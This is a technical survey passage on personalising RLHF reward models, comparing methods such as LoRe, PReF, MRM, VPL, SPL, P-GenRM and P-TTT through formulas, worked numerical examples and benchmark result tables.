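SharedRep-RLHF uses the same form for groups. For an example with two base functions, suppose one answer scores (2, 0) and another scores (0, 1):

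| Person's weights | Reward of first answer | Reward of second answer | Chance of choosing the first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 1.6 | 0.2 | 80% |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 40% |

The two people rank the answers in opposite orders, which a single shared reward cannot do.

The size of the weights matters as well as their ratio. Doubling the first person's weights to (1.6, 0.4) leaves their ranking unchanged but raises their chance of choosing the first answer to 94%, so larger weights describe someone whose choices are more consistent. As Freedman explains, LoRe requires weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. Because the total is fixed, the weights can't represent this difference in consistency. A person who dislikes something that others like also can't have a negative weight on it, so the model needs another base function with the opposite sign. Freedman's own system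 allows negative weights for this reason.

To learn the base functions, a developer needs comparisons from many people, with a record of who made each one. In LoRe, the base functions are separate output layers on one shared network, and training fits them and everybody's weights at the same time. PReF arranges the data as a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair of responses. An entry is 1 if the person chose the first response and 0 if they chose the second, and most entries are missing.

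Fitting weights and base functions at the same time is unstable, because the model multiplies one by the other and the loss has many local minima. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore get starting values from singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a table by a few underlying patterns. They then adjust both the weights and the base functions to make the observed choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights.

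The learned functions have no fixed meaning. In the example, a developer could replace the first base function with the sum of both and subtract each person's first weight from their second without changing any reward. The weights (0.8, 0.2) would become (0.8, −0.6), and a reader might conclude that this person dislikes the second quality. The developer can use the weights to predict choices, but has to look at examples to find out what the weights represent.

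### Fitting the weights for a new person

Once the base functions are fixed, finding a new person's weights is an ordinary logistic regression. Let $d_s$ be the list of base scores for the response they chose in comparison $s$, minus the list for the response they rejected. Their weights minimise

$$-\sum_s\log\sigma(w\cdot d_s)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. This loss has a single minimum, so the instability disappears.

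Suppose a new person chooses the first answer in the example, which gives $d_1=(2,-1)$. With $\lambda=1$, the best weights are (0.47, −0.24), and the model predicts a 76% chance of the same choice next time. One comparison isn't enough to tell whether this person likes the first quality or dislikes the second, so the fit gives the first a positive weight and the second a smaller negative one.

PReF picks the next comparison to reduce this kind of uncertainty. It looks for the pair whose reward gap could vary most among weights that are still plausible, which means finding the difference $d$ of a given length that maximises

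$$d^\top H^{-1}d,\qquad H=\lambda I+\sum_s\sigma'(w\cdot d_s)\,d_s d_s^\top$$

The matrix $H$ records how much the earlier choices have revealed in each direction. Here they have revealed something about the direction (2, −1) but nothing about the perpendicular direction, (1, 2). PReF therefore asks the person to choose between two answers, one of which scores 1 higher than the other on the first quality and 2 higher on the second. To write the two answers, it steers a language model towards opposite sets of scores.

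This is sensible if the developer knows nothing about people's weights. But if everyone had one of the two sets of weights in the table, the question would barely distinguish the two types, because one would choose the higher-scoring answer 77% of the time and the other 86%. Reaching 95% confidence about someone's type would typically take more than 100 comparisons like this one, but only eight or nine like the first. The best question depends on what other people are like, which PReF's rule does not take into account.

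PReF still needs few comparisons. With simulated users, Shenfeld and colleagues found that five comparisons from a new person were enough for PReF to beat a standard reward model, and that training a reward model for that person from scratch took up to 30 times as many. Real users who each gave ten comparisons preferred PReF's answers to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time. This is encouraging, but a comparison with default answers does not separate the benefit of personal weights from the benefit of selecting for any reasonable reward.

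### Learning a good starting point

One way to use what other people are like is to start a new person from weights that adapt well. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, propose Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), which keeps the weighted sum of base functions and learns a shared set of starting weights $w_0$. The training procedure has an inner and an outer loop. The inner loop imitates the arrival of a new person by taking a gradient step on a few of their comparisons:

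$$w_i=w_0-\alpha\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_i(w_0)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the Bradley–Terry loss on those comparisons and $\alpha$ is the step size. The outer loop tests the adapted weights $w_i$ on the person's other comparisons, then changes both $w_0$ and the base functions to improve the result. Training therefore favours a starting point that works well after one step, even if another would fit the average person better.

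In the worked example, suppose a new person's weights start at (0.5, 0.5), which give the first answer the higher reward, but the person chooses the second. After one update with a step size of 0.2, their weights become (0.25, 0.62), and the second answer now has the higher reward.

Cai and colleagues also give more influence to people whose choices are difficult to predict. In the outer loop, they multiply each person's loss $L_i$ by

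$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{L_i-\tau}{\gamma}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is the median loss in the current batch and $\gamma$ controls how sharply the weight changes. At $\gamma=0.5$, a person whose loss is 0.5 above the median gets a weight of 0.73, and one whose loss is 0.5 below it gets 0.27. The main experiments use only two people per update, so someone counts as difficult if the model predicts their choices worse than those of one other person. As with group-robust DPO, people may also be hard to predict because they choose inconsistently.

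MRM's tests used real annotators. The table gives accuracy for new annotators, who were not in the training data but supplied some comparisons. The Reddit figures use 100 comparisons from each training annotator and 50 from each new one.

| Reward model | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One shared reward | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| PAL | 61.4% | 65.9% |
| LoRe | 63.1% | 68.6% |
| MRM | 64.9% | 69.0% |
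| MRM with a newer base model | 65.2% | 69.6% |

PAL and LoRe did worse than the shared reward on PRISM, where each person took part in only about six conversations, half of which were used for testing. With so little data, fitting the wrong weights can hurt performance more than ignoring differences between people. MRM did better than the shared reward, but on the same base model it gained only 0.7 percentage points on PRISM and 1.2 on Reddit.

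Most of MRM's advantage seems to come from parts of the training procedure other than personal rankings. With a single base function, a person's weight can only scale the reward, so everyone gets the same ranking unless a weight is negative. Yet Cai and colleagues report that adding a second base function improved results only slightly, and that adding more hardly helped.

For the 10% of new PRISM users on whom MRM was least accurate, it predicted 37.9% of choices correctly, or 37.2% without the extra weight on difficult people. Selecting the worst results guarantees a low figure, which can fall below 50% even if the model is equally accurate for everyone. If the true accuracy were 65% for everyone and each person had ten test comparisons, the worst 10% would average about 37% by chance.

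Cai and colleagues varied how many comparisons new people supplied, and every method they tested this way became steadily more accurate with more comparisons. MRM was the most accurate at every number, while LoRe improved noticeably only at larger numbers. However, most people would not want to fill in a long questionnaire before using a chatbot.

### Learning while answering questions

An assistant could instead learn from the questions people already have. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, study a tutor with six teaching styles, including rigorous proof, worked examples and guiding questions. For each question, the tutor chooses two styles and shows an answer in each, and the student picks one. The system starts with no preference data. Students arrive one after another and ask 24 questions each.

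The CODuel method describes a student by seven numbers. Six are preferences for the teaching styles. The seventh measures how closely the student's choices follow an automated rating of which style suits the question. It is included because a student may want a proof for one question and numbered steps for the next. After each session, CODuel updates a model of how these numbers vary across students, and uses it to make the starting estimate for the next student. CODuel switches this model off when it predicts past students' choices no better than learning from each student alone.

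Since the student has to read both answers, both count. If $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the utilities of the answers shown and $U^*$ is the utility of the best available answer, the cost of a question is

$$2U^*-U_1-U_2$$

Even a perfect tutor loses some value because it must show two different styles. If the best three styles are worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, showing the top two loses 0.1, while showing the first and third loses 0.3, of which 0.2 is avoidable. Puech and colleagues report how much of the avoidable loss from random pairs a method removes, as a percentage, so random choice scores 0 and always showing the best two scores 100.

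The table gives scores for three sets of simulated students, none of whom the researchers had used to develop the method:

| Method | Eight written profiles | 350 combinations of traits | 350 combinations with quirks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same two styles for everyone | 5 | 17 | 22 |
| Learning each student alone | 30 | 27 | 28 |
| Best existing method | 33 | 38 | 38 |
| CODuel | 48 | 44 | 46 |
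| Best linear choice in hindsight | 85 | 81 | 82 |

The method in the second row is CODuel without the population model, so learning from earlier students adds 17 or 18 points. The scores cover all 24 questions, including the first few, when the tutor knew little about the student. This partly explains the large gap to the last row, since the hindsight method has the right numbers from the first question. Puech and colleagues don't report accuracy after each comparison, so it is unclear how many choices a student must make before the tutor becomes useful.

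CODuel sometimes shows a worse pair now because the student's choice will help later. In tests on the development students, this did 0.5% better than always showing the most promising pair, but the difference was not statistically significant. Choosing questions carefully may matter less when the system learns from questions the student was asking anyway.

A language model simulated the students and judged the answers. To check its judgments, two of the researchers judged 204 comparisons using the same student profiles. The model's judgments matched theirs 74% and 73% of the time, and the two researchers' judgments matched each other's 70% of the time. This suggests that the model's judgments reflected the profiles about as well as a person's would, but real students may not behave like profiles. Puech and colleagues also caution that the teaching style a student prefers may not be the one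 that best supports learning.

### Variational Preference Learning

The methods so far fit a person's numbers by solving a small estimation problem. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) train a network, called an encoder, to do this instead. Their method, VPL, passes a person's comparisons through the encoder, which outputs a latent vector $z$, a list of numbers with no preset meaning. The encoder can produce $z$ for a new person in one pass, without any fitting. The reward model takes $z$ along with the prompt $x$ and response $y$, and its score $r(x,y,z)$ need not be a weighted sum.

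For each comparison, the encoder takes a language model's representation of the two responses. An attention layer then combines the comparisons into a mean and a standard deviation for every number in $z$. A wide distribution means that the comparisons have not settled what this person wants. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{h}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid D_h)}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+,z)-r(x,y^-,z)\big)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid D_h)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\Big]$$

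where $h$ is a person, $D_h$ contains some of their comparisons and $q$ is the distribution that the encoder outputs. The first term rewards the model for predicting the person's choices with a vector drawn from $q$. The second penalises $q$ for differing from a standard normal distribution $p$, so that the encoder doesn't memorise each person's data. The weight $\beta$ applies to the description of the person here, not to the policy.

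For one number in $z$, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the KL penalty is $\tfrac12(\mu^2+s^2-1-\ln s^2)$. The penalty is 0.82 when the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5. It is zero when the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, but then the number contains no information about the person.

### Putting different people's rewards on one scale

The policy also depends on $z$. During training, VPL draws many values of $z$ and teaches one policy to maximise the matching reward for each. But the rewards for some values of $z$ can be far larger than for others because, as Poddar and colleagues point out, comparisons don't put different people's rewards on a common scale. Welfare rules have the same difficulty with groups. For someone who always chooses consistently, the size of the reward gap between two responses depends on when training stops. A policy trained on everyone's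 rewards would then mostly serve the people with the largest rewards.

Their solution replaces each reward with the average probability that this person would prefer the response to others in the data:

$$\tilde r(y,z)=\mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\sigma\big(r(y,z)-r(y',z)\big)\big]$$

This is a Borda count computed from one person's predicted choices. It lies between 0 and 1 and ranks responses in the same order as that person's original reward.

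This rescaling only partly corrects the difference in spread between people's rewards. Suppose one person's rewards for three responses are 10, 5 and 0, and another's are 1, 0.5 and 0. Replacing each reward with the response's average probability of being preferred to the other two gives 0.997, 0.5 and 0.003 for the first person, and 0.68, 0.5 and 0.32 for the second. The spread of the first person's rewards falls from ten times the second's to almost three times. In a maze task, policies trained on the rescaled rewards reached the right goal more often than those trained on the original ones.

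### What VPL achieved

Poddar and colleagues trained policies only in simulated control tasks, such as steering towards a preferred location in a maze or putting a bowl where the user wants it. Policies trained on a shared reward often went to the same location regardless of the user. VPL's policy inferred the location from a few comparisons, and in the maze it did about as well as a policy that received the true goal. It performed equally well with half as many comparisons when they were chosen to reveal the most about $z$.

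The experiments with language models measured only how accurately the reward model predicted choices. One dataset consisted of pet descriptions ranked by two simulated users, who disagreed about the middle of their rankings. The others came from UltraFeedback, which has separate ratings of each response for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. In those, each simulated user always chose the response rated higher on one quality.

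| Test | Language model | Shared reward | DPL | VPL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pets, disagreements only | GPT-2 | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |
| Two user types | GPT-2 | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| Two user types | Llama-2-7B | 47.2% | 49.5% | 76.4% |
| Four user types | GPT-2 | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |

These are large gains, but the researchers had removed the UltraFeedback pairs on which all user types agreed. On a pair that divides two equally common types, any shared reward is right for one and wrong for the other, so its accuracy cannot average more than 50%. The tests show that VPL can tell user types apart and use that information, but not how often this would matter on ordinary prompts, where people agree more.

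Identifying users was also easier than it would be in a real product. The encoder's comparisons came from a fixed set of 100 for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama, much like a short survey. VPL still beat the other methods when Poddar and colleagues reversed 25% of each user's choices, which is similar to users answering carelessly. When they reversed 50%, the choices contained no information and VPL matched the shared reward.

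The advantage disappeared with real annotators. In tests by Cai and colleagues, VPL predicted 64.0% of new PRISM users' choices, against 64.2% for the shared reward, and 67.7% on Reddit summaries, against 67.8%. They attribute this to having little feedback from each person. Another possible reason is that the reward model had stopped using the latent vector.

### Posterior collapse

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL can end up with one shared reward for everyone. This happens when the encoder gives everyone nearly the same distribution and the reward model learns not to use $z$. Researchers had long known of this failure, called posterior collapse, in other models that use latent vectors, but Kim and Kim believe they are the first to report it in preference learning.

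They measure it with active units, the share of numbers in the latent vector whose mean varies noticeably from person to person. On their version of the test with four user types, VPL had no active units at any of the three KL weights they tried. With Llama-3.1-8B, VPL was about 57% accurate, the same as a shared reward.

The KL penalty probably did not cause the collapse, even though ignoring the comparisons makes it zero. The three weights were tiny, from $3\times10^{-7}$ to $3\times10^{-5}$. At $3\times10^{-6}$, even 1,000 numbers, each with a penalty of 0.82 before weighting, would add only about 0.0025 to the loss, whereas guessing at random gives a loss of 0.69 per comparison. At the smallest weight, VPL also collapsed on the easier test with two user types, so relaxing the penalty further would probably not have helped.

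Kim and Kim suggest two other causes. Comparisons of long texts are noisy and hard to compress, so early in training $z$ is of little use and the reward model learns to ignore it. The reward model also receives the full prompt and response, which are enough to predict many choices without information about who made them. Once the reward model ignores $z$, the encoder receives little signal about how to improve.

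A vector can also vary between people without being useful. On the test with two user types, at the middle KL weight, 91% of VPL's units were active with Llama-3.1-8B, but VPL's accuracy was 62.7%, compared with 62.6% for the shared reward. A developer therefore needs to check both that the vector varies between people and that it improves predictions.

### Swap-guided Preference Learning

Kim and Kim noticed what a working encoder does when they reverse all of a person's choices. If the encoder has collapsed, this imaginary opposite gets the same vector as the original person. In runs that did not collapse, the mean changed sign and the variance stayed the same. Their method, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL), trains the encoder to behave this way:

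$$\tfrac12\big(1+\cos(\mu,\mu_{\text{swap}})\big)+\tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(1-\cos(\ell,\ell_{\text{swap}})\big)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the latent vector and $\ell$ is the logarithm of its variance. The subscript marks the values for the reversed choices, and $\eta$ balances the two terms. The first term is 1 if reversing the choices leaves the mean unchanged and 0 if the mean then points in exactly the opposite direction. The second term is 0 when the log-variances point in the same direction.

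The logistic regression in PReF has this property automatically. Its loss is symmetric, so reversing every choice turns the weights (0.47, −0.24) into (−0.47, 0.24) and leaves their uncertainty unchanged. An encoder, as a general-purpose network, has to learn the symmetry. However, the first term of the extra loss uses cosine similarity, which ignores length, so two opposite means can satisfy it even if both are too small to affect the reward.

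SPL also changes how the encoder produces $z$. VPL draws it from a normal distribution, which has a single peak. SPL starts from the same kind of draw, $z_0$, and transforms it in two steps:

$$z_k=\mu_k(z_{k-1},c_d)+\sigma_k(z_{k-1},c_s)\odot z_{k-1}$$

The networks $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ shift and rescale the vector, and $\odot$ multiplies it number by number. Both networks use extra information $c$ from the encoder, which SPL splits by means of the reversed choices:

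$$c_d=\tfrac12(c-c_{\text{swap}}),\qquad c_s=\tfrac12(c+c_{\text{swap}})$$

If $c$ is (3, 1) for a person and (−1, 1) for their opposite, then $c_d=(2,0)$ and $c_s=(1,1)$. $c_d$ changes sign when the preferences are reversed, and it controls the shift. $c_s$ describes what stays the same, such as the prompts' topics, and controls the scale. Finally, SPL uses $z$ to rescale and shift the reward model's representation of each response, so that $z$ can have a strong effect when it is informative and a weak one otherwise.

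These are the results with Llama-3.1-8B:

| Reward model | Pets | Two user types | Four user types |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared reward | 60.7% | 62.6% | 57.4% |
| VPL | 75.3% | 62.7% | 57.1% |
| SPL | 100% | 63.7% | 62.2% |

The shared reward scored about 63% on two user types in Kim and Kim's experiments and about 50% in Poddar and colleagues', so the set-ups must differ and the scores can't be compared across the two papers. SPL beat VPL by 1 percentage point with two user types and by 5 points with four, where VPL had collapsed. At least 70% of SPL's units were active in every setting used for this comparison, and SPL added less than 2% to the training time.

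Requiring the mean to change sign accounts for little of this improvement by itself. Adding only the loss for this requirement to VPL, on the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, raised the share of active units from 0 to 46% but accuracy only from 57.0% to 57.6%. Removing the loss from the full method, on the larger model, lowered accuracy from 62.2% to 62.1%. The two-step transformation, which also depends on reversing the choices, seems to matter more. Accuracy was 60.6% with an ordinary transformation that doesn't split $c$.

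The loss and the conditioning help more when the data are noisy. With 25% of the choices reversed, SPL on the smaller model still reached 61.4%. This fell to 58.1% when Kim and Kim removed the conditioning, and the model collapsed when they removed the loss as well. Real annotators make mistakes, so these results support the full method better than the results on clean data do.

SPL is less accurate when it has fewer comparisons from each user. When each simulated user supplied only two to four, its accuracy with four user types fell from 61.6% to 58.1% on the smaller model, just over 1 point above the shared reward. The simulated users also followed one rating exactly, which real people don't. Kim and Kim acknowledge that asking for separate comparisons is a burden, and they hope to extend the method to preferences expressed in ordinary conversation.

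## Representing a person's preferences as text

A reward model built from a language model can also take information about a person as text, alongside the prompt and the response. The text may describe the person, state a criterion for judging answers, or list comparisons the person has already made. A language model has usually learned what "the user is a beginner" means before preference training, whereas the vectors in VPL and the weights on learned base functions get their meaning only from training on many people's choices.

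Suppose someone asks how to sharpen a kitchen knife. A two-line answer gives the grit of the stone, the angle and the number of strokes. A longer answer explains what a whetstone is, how to hold the blade and how to tell when the edge is sharp. Experienced cooks value the short answer 2 points more than the long one, and beginners value it 2 points less. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 88% of experienced cooks and 12% of beginners choose the short answer. If 70% of annotators are experienced, they collectively choose the short answer in 65% of comparisons, so a reward model with no information about the user ranks it first for everyone. Adding "the user is a beginner" to the input should reverse the order.

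### Choosing a context and judging within it

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, call this kind of added information a context. They split the task into choosing the context and judging the responses within it. Let $\Delta_c$ be the true reward gap between two responses in the correct context $c$, and let $\hat\Delta$ be the model's estimate. If the model uses the context $\hat c$, its error satisfies

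$$|\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_{\hat c}|\;\le\;|\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_c|+|\hat\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$$

The first term on the right is the error the model would make even in the correct context. The second is how much its estimate changes because it used a different context. For a beginner, the true gap between the short and long answers about knives is −2. Suppose the model estimates −1.5 for beginners and 1.8 for experienced cooks, and wrongly treats this user as experienced. The two terms are then 0.5 and 3.3. Asking the user whether they are a beginner would help much more than collecting further comparisons.

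The bound is just the triangle inequality, so it doesn't show that splitting the task reduces the total error. A context can also be so specific that choosing it is the whole problem. For example, the context "The preferred response is the short one" makes judging trivial, but choosing that context requires working out which response the person prefers.

To test the judging step, Pitis and colleagues built RPR, one of the datasets later used for *MiCRo*. Each prompt has two responses and two contexts that favour opposite responses, so a model given no context can only guess which is preferred. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A criterion about nutrition and history favours one essay, and a criterion about the economics of the food industry favours the other. In one version of the dataset the context is a criterion like these, and in the other it is a short scenario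 from which the model has to infer what matters.

| Reward model | No context | Criterion | Scenario |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral reward model, 7B | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same model fine-tuned to use context | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70B | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 90.1% | 74.8% |

GPT-4 Turbo generated the RPR dataset, and the researchers deliberately made the correct choice clear once the context is known. The fine-tuned model had also trained on other RPR examples, but it was still more accurate than the original Mistral model on a separate dataset of system prompts (78.7% compared with 67.9%).

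Models were much worse at following a context that contradicted their usual judgement. Pitis and colleagues took comparisons made by users of Chatbot Arena and added an instruction to give poor responses higher ratings. A model that followed this instruction should have disagreed with most of the users' choices. The original Mistral model still agreed with 65% of them, the fine-tuned one with 52% and Llama 3 Instruct 70B with 35%.

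Choosing the context was harder still. When GPT-4 guessed a context from the prompt and the two responses, the fine-tuned model's accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose only from 77.2% to 78.1%. Accuracy reached 90.9% when GPT-4 could also see which response the user had chosen, but that figure is too high because the context may have given away the answer.

A person's other choices are a fairer source for a description of their preferences. Pitis and colleagues wrote five user profiles, had GPT-4 Turbo choose responses as each user would, and asked it to infer each profile from a sample of those choices. The fine-tuned model correctly predicted 53% of new choices with no profile, 64% with a profile inferred from two choices, 76% with one inferred from 32, and 80% with the true profile. Real people would probably be harder to describe, since the same language model made the choices and inferred the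 profiles in this experiment.

### Selecting examples of a persona

A prompt can include examples without a description of the person. *PICLe* (Choi and Li, 2024) is an early method for selecting those examples. It is meant to make a language model answer as a given persona would, such as an agreeable or narcissistic one. The model answers yes or no to whether it would say a statement such as "I treat people coldly", and the prompt includes three example statements with the persona's answers. PICLe does not train a reward model or predict which of two responses a person prefers.

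To select the examples, PICLe fine-tunes a copy of the language model on statements that fit the persona. It then scores each statement $x$ by

$$\delta(x)=\log p_{\text{persona}}(x)-\log p_{\text{original}}(x)$$

where the two probabilities come from the fine-tuned copy and the original model. If a statement has a log-probability of −20 under the copy and −32 under the original, its score is 12. Another with −15 and −17 scores only 2. PICLe prefers the first, although the second is more probable under the copy, because the first is more distinctive of the persona.

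Across 99 personas, Llama-2 gave the persona's answer 65.5% of the time with no examples, 79.7% with three random examples and 88.1% with examples chosen by PICLe. With a description of the persona that the model wrote itself, the figure was 74.9%, so examples worked better than a description in this test. But agreeing with statements about personality is a much narrower task than judging answers for a real user, and PICLe could choose from hundreds of labelled statements.

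### Writing a persona from past choices

A system usually has only a few comparisons from a real user and no explanation for any of them. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) have a language model guess why a person preferred each response. They keep only guesses that lead the model to predict the person's actual choice, and check sets of these guesses against the person's other comparisons. The model turns the remaining guesses into a persona. The prompt combines this persona with the past comparisons that most improve predictions.

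PLUS, introduced in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025), trains a summariser and a reward model together. A summary earns a higher reward if it helps the reward model predict the person's choices. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to infer a personal reward function from a few labelled preferences, without a summary.

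One persona may not suit every request. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *P-GenRM* that someone might want brief answers while driving and expressive ones in casual conversation. Their reward model writes an evaluation before it gives a score. It infers a persona for the current request from three past comparisons, turns the persona into a weighted rubric, and scores each response against that rubric. When one PRISM user asked for music recommendations, the rubric weighted accuracy at 20% and creativity at 10%. When the same user asked about moral responsibility, it weighted accuracy and nuance at 25% and openness to different viewpoints at 15%, and omitted creativity. *EXACT* (2026) handles changing preferences more simply, by storing readable attributes for each user and adding only the relevant ones to the prompt.

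### How P-GenRM works

Training has three stages. The model first learns to imitate evaluations written by OpenAI's o3 model. Next comes reinforcement learning with group relative policy optimisation. Each evaluation earns

$$0.5\times\text{coverage}+1.0\times\text{correct}$$

where coverage is another language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the evaluation reflects the person's explicit preferences. "Correct" is 1 if the response the person chose gets the higher score and 0 otherwise. An evaluation with a coverage of 0.6 and the right ranking earns 1.3, while one with full coverage and the wrong ranking earns 0.5. In the last stage, the researchers gradually add more difficult pairs and reward only the ranking.

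P-GenRM also groups similar users. It converts each written analysis of a person's preferences into a vector, divides the vectors into 50 clusters, and adjusts the centre of each cluster to help predict the members' choices. For a new request, it finds the nearest cluster and the most similar users within it.

The model can then spend more computation on each judgement. It writes $m$ separate rubrics for the person and also scores the response from the point of view of $n$ similar users:

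$$s(y)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}s_j(y)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}s'_k(y)$$

Here $s_j$ is the score from one of the person's own rubrics and $s'_k$ is the score for a similar user. The two averages count equally, so similar users' scores can reverse the person's own ranking. Suppose answer A averages 7 on the person's own rubrics and 5 on the similar users' scores, while answer B averages 6 and 8. B ranks higher, with a total of 14 against 12, even though the person's own rubrics favour A.

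Zhang and colleagues tested P-GenRM on PersonalRewardBench, which Ryan and colleagues had assembled from real users of Chatbot Arena and PRISM. These are the accuracies with Llama-3.1-8B:

| Reward model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language model as judge, no user information | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| The same judge with SynthesizeMe prompts | 61.1% | 54.7% |
| VPL | 58.1% | 58.3% |
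| One shared reward | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| Reward model trained with SynthesizeMe prompts | 69.8% | 62.8% |
| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM with 16 rubrics and 8 similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |

The shared reward beat VPL and the prompted judges by a wide margin. Its training on thousands of comparisons from the same two sources helped more than knowing a little about each person. P-GenRM beat the shared reward by 5.5 percentage points on Chatbot Arena and 2 on PRISM before using any extra computation. These are good results for real annotators, although the benchmark favours personalisation because it keeps only comparisons on which automated judges disagreed.

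The similar users contributed less than the design suggests. With 32 rubrics for the person and no similar users, accuracy on Chatbot Arena was 75.6%, practically the same as the best result. With eight similar users and none of the person's own rubrics, it was 66.9%. With 16 rubrics for the person, increasing the number of similar users from 8 to 16 lowered accuracy from 75.9% to 72.6%, probably because the extra users were less similar to the person. They could not have outweighed the person's own rubrics, because the weight of each average is fixed.

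### P-GenRM with new users

P-GenRM's accuracy depends heavily on having three past comparisons from a user. On Chatbot Arena it was 59.8% with one comparison, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. With one or two, P-GenRM did worse than the shared reward, so a developer would do better to use the shared reward until a new user has made three choices.

Zhang and colleagues also tested P-GenRM on new users from LaMP-QA, a dataset of online forum questions that was not used in training. Six language models answered each question. Three judges, two of which were among the six, then scored the answers against the asker's requirements. P-GenRM scored the same answers after receiving three of the asker's past interactions. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.64 with those of the judges, compared with 0.62 for Qwen3-235B, a far larger model, and 0.52 for the untrained Llama-3.1-8B.

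This is weak evidence about individual users. The correlation compares how P-GenRM and the judges ranked the six language models overall, separately for each of three topics. A reward model could rank them well by recognising which write better answers, without learning anything about the people asking. A correlation between two rankings of six items can only change in steps of about 0.06, and P-GenRM was one step ahead of Qwen3-235B on two topics and one step behind on the third.

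### Swapping the labels on past choices

*Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) reports that reward models given a person's past comparisons in their prompt mostly fail to use the information about which response the person preferred. Better predictions therefore don't show that a reward model uses the person's recorded preferences.

Their test gives a reward model four past comparisons, with the responses labelled as chosen or rejected, and asks it to judge a new pair. The researchers then swap the labels on some of the past comparisons but don't change the text. They keep only cases where the new history implies the opposite preference on the new pair, so a model that was right before should now change its answer. On average, the models changed their answer in only 14% of cases. *In-Context Personalized Alignment with Feedback History under Counterfactual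 Evaluation* had earlier found that language models without special training struggle to infer preferences from past feedback.

The models did use the comparisons. On a dataset with two types of user, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters reached 99.8% accuracy on its training data with past comparisons in the prompt and 49.6% without them. On new pairs, it reached only 51.9% even with the comparisons. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts in the text. One possibility is that the models memorised the training examples, since the four comparisons came from a pool of 100 and the particular combination could identify an example and its answer. Instructing them to pay attention to the labels did not reliably help.

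The finding may not apply to larger models. Those tested had at most 1 billion parameters and did little better than chance on some of the datasets, so many of their correct answers in the swap test were probably lucky guesses, unaffected by the history. Some evidence suggests that larger models make better use of context. In tests by Ryan and colleagues on Chatbot Arena, adding selected past comparisons to the prompt raised a 70-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 56.7% to 62.0%, but didn't help a 3-billion-parameter one. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) found examples in the prompt highly effective for generating answers with models of 3 billion parameters or more. Neither result shows that the models used the labels, because examples can help just by showing a person's interests. P-GenRM would be a good candidate for the swap test.

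### Writing past choices into temporary weights

Wang and colleagues propose Preference-Aligned Test-Time Training (P-TTT), which stores past choices in a small set of temporary weights. Each layer of a language model contains a matrix $W$ that turns a list of intermediate numbers $k$ into the output $Wk$. P-TTT makes a personal copy of this matrix in every sixth layer. Let $k^+$ and $k^-$ be the intermediate numbers at the last token of the chosen and rejected responses in a past comparison. The update is

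$$W\leftarrow W+\eta\,v\,(k^+-k^-)^\top$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $v$ is a direction computed from the layer that outputs the reward. When the model scores a new response with intermediate numbers $k$, this update changes the matrix's output by

$$\eta\,v\,\langle k^+-k^-,\,k\rangle$$

If the new response resembles the chosen response more than the rejected one, the inner product is positive and the output moves toward higher reward.

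Suppose $k^+=(1,0)$, $k^-=(0,1)$ and $\eta=0.5$, and a unit step along $v$ adds 1 to the reward. A new response with $k=(0.9,0.2)$ gains $0.5\times0.7=0.35$. Another with $k=(0.3,0.8)$ loses 0.25, so the gap between them changes by 0.60 in favour of the first. Swapping the labels changes the gap by 0.60 in the other direction. SPL has to train its encoder to produce this reversal, whereas here the reversal follows from the formula. The swap doesn't always change which response ranks higher. If the first response was ahead by 1, its lead is 1.6 with the original labels and 0.4 with the swapped ones.

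The model computes everything the update needs while processing the person's past comparisons, so each user requires only one forward pass and no backpropagation. Before deployment, the researchers train the shared parameters so that the updated weights predict a person's other choices.

In the swap test, P-TTT changed its answer in 78% of cases. It also made more accurate predictions on new pairs. These are the results with Llama-3.2-1B and four past comparisons per user:

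| Reward model | Two user types | Four user types | PersonalLLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One shared reward | 49.9% | 58.5% | 50.0% |
| Past comparisons in the prompt | 51.9% | 60.1% | 56.0% |
| PLUS | 51.4% | 58.7% | 50.8% |
| SPL | 50.6% | 59.2% | 50.1% |
| MRM | 70.7% | 62.3% | 57.4% |
| P-TTT | 74.5% | 64.6% | 62.5% |

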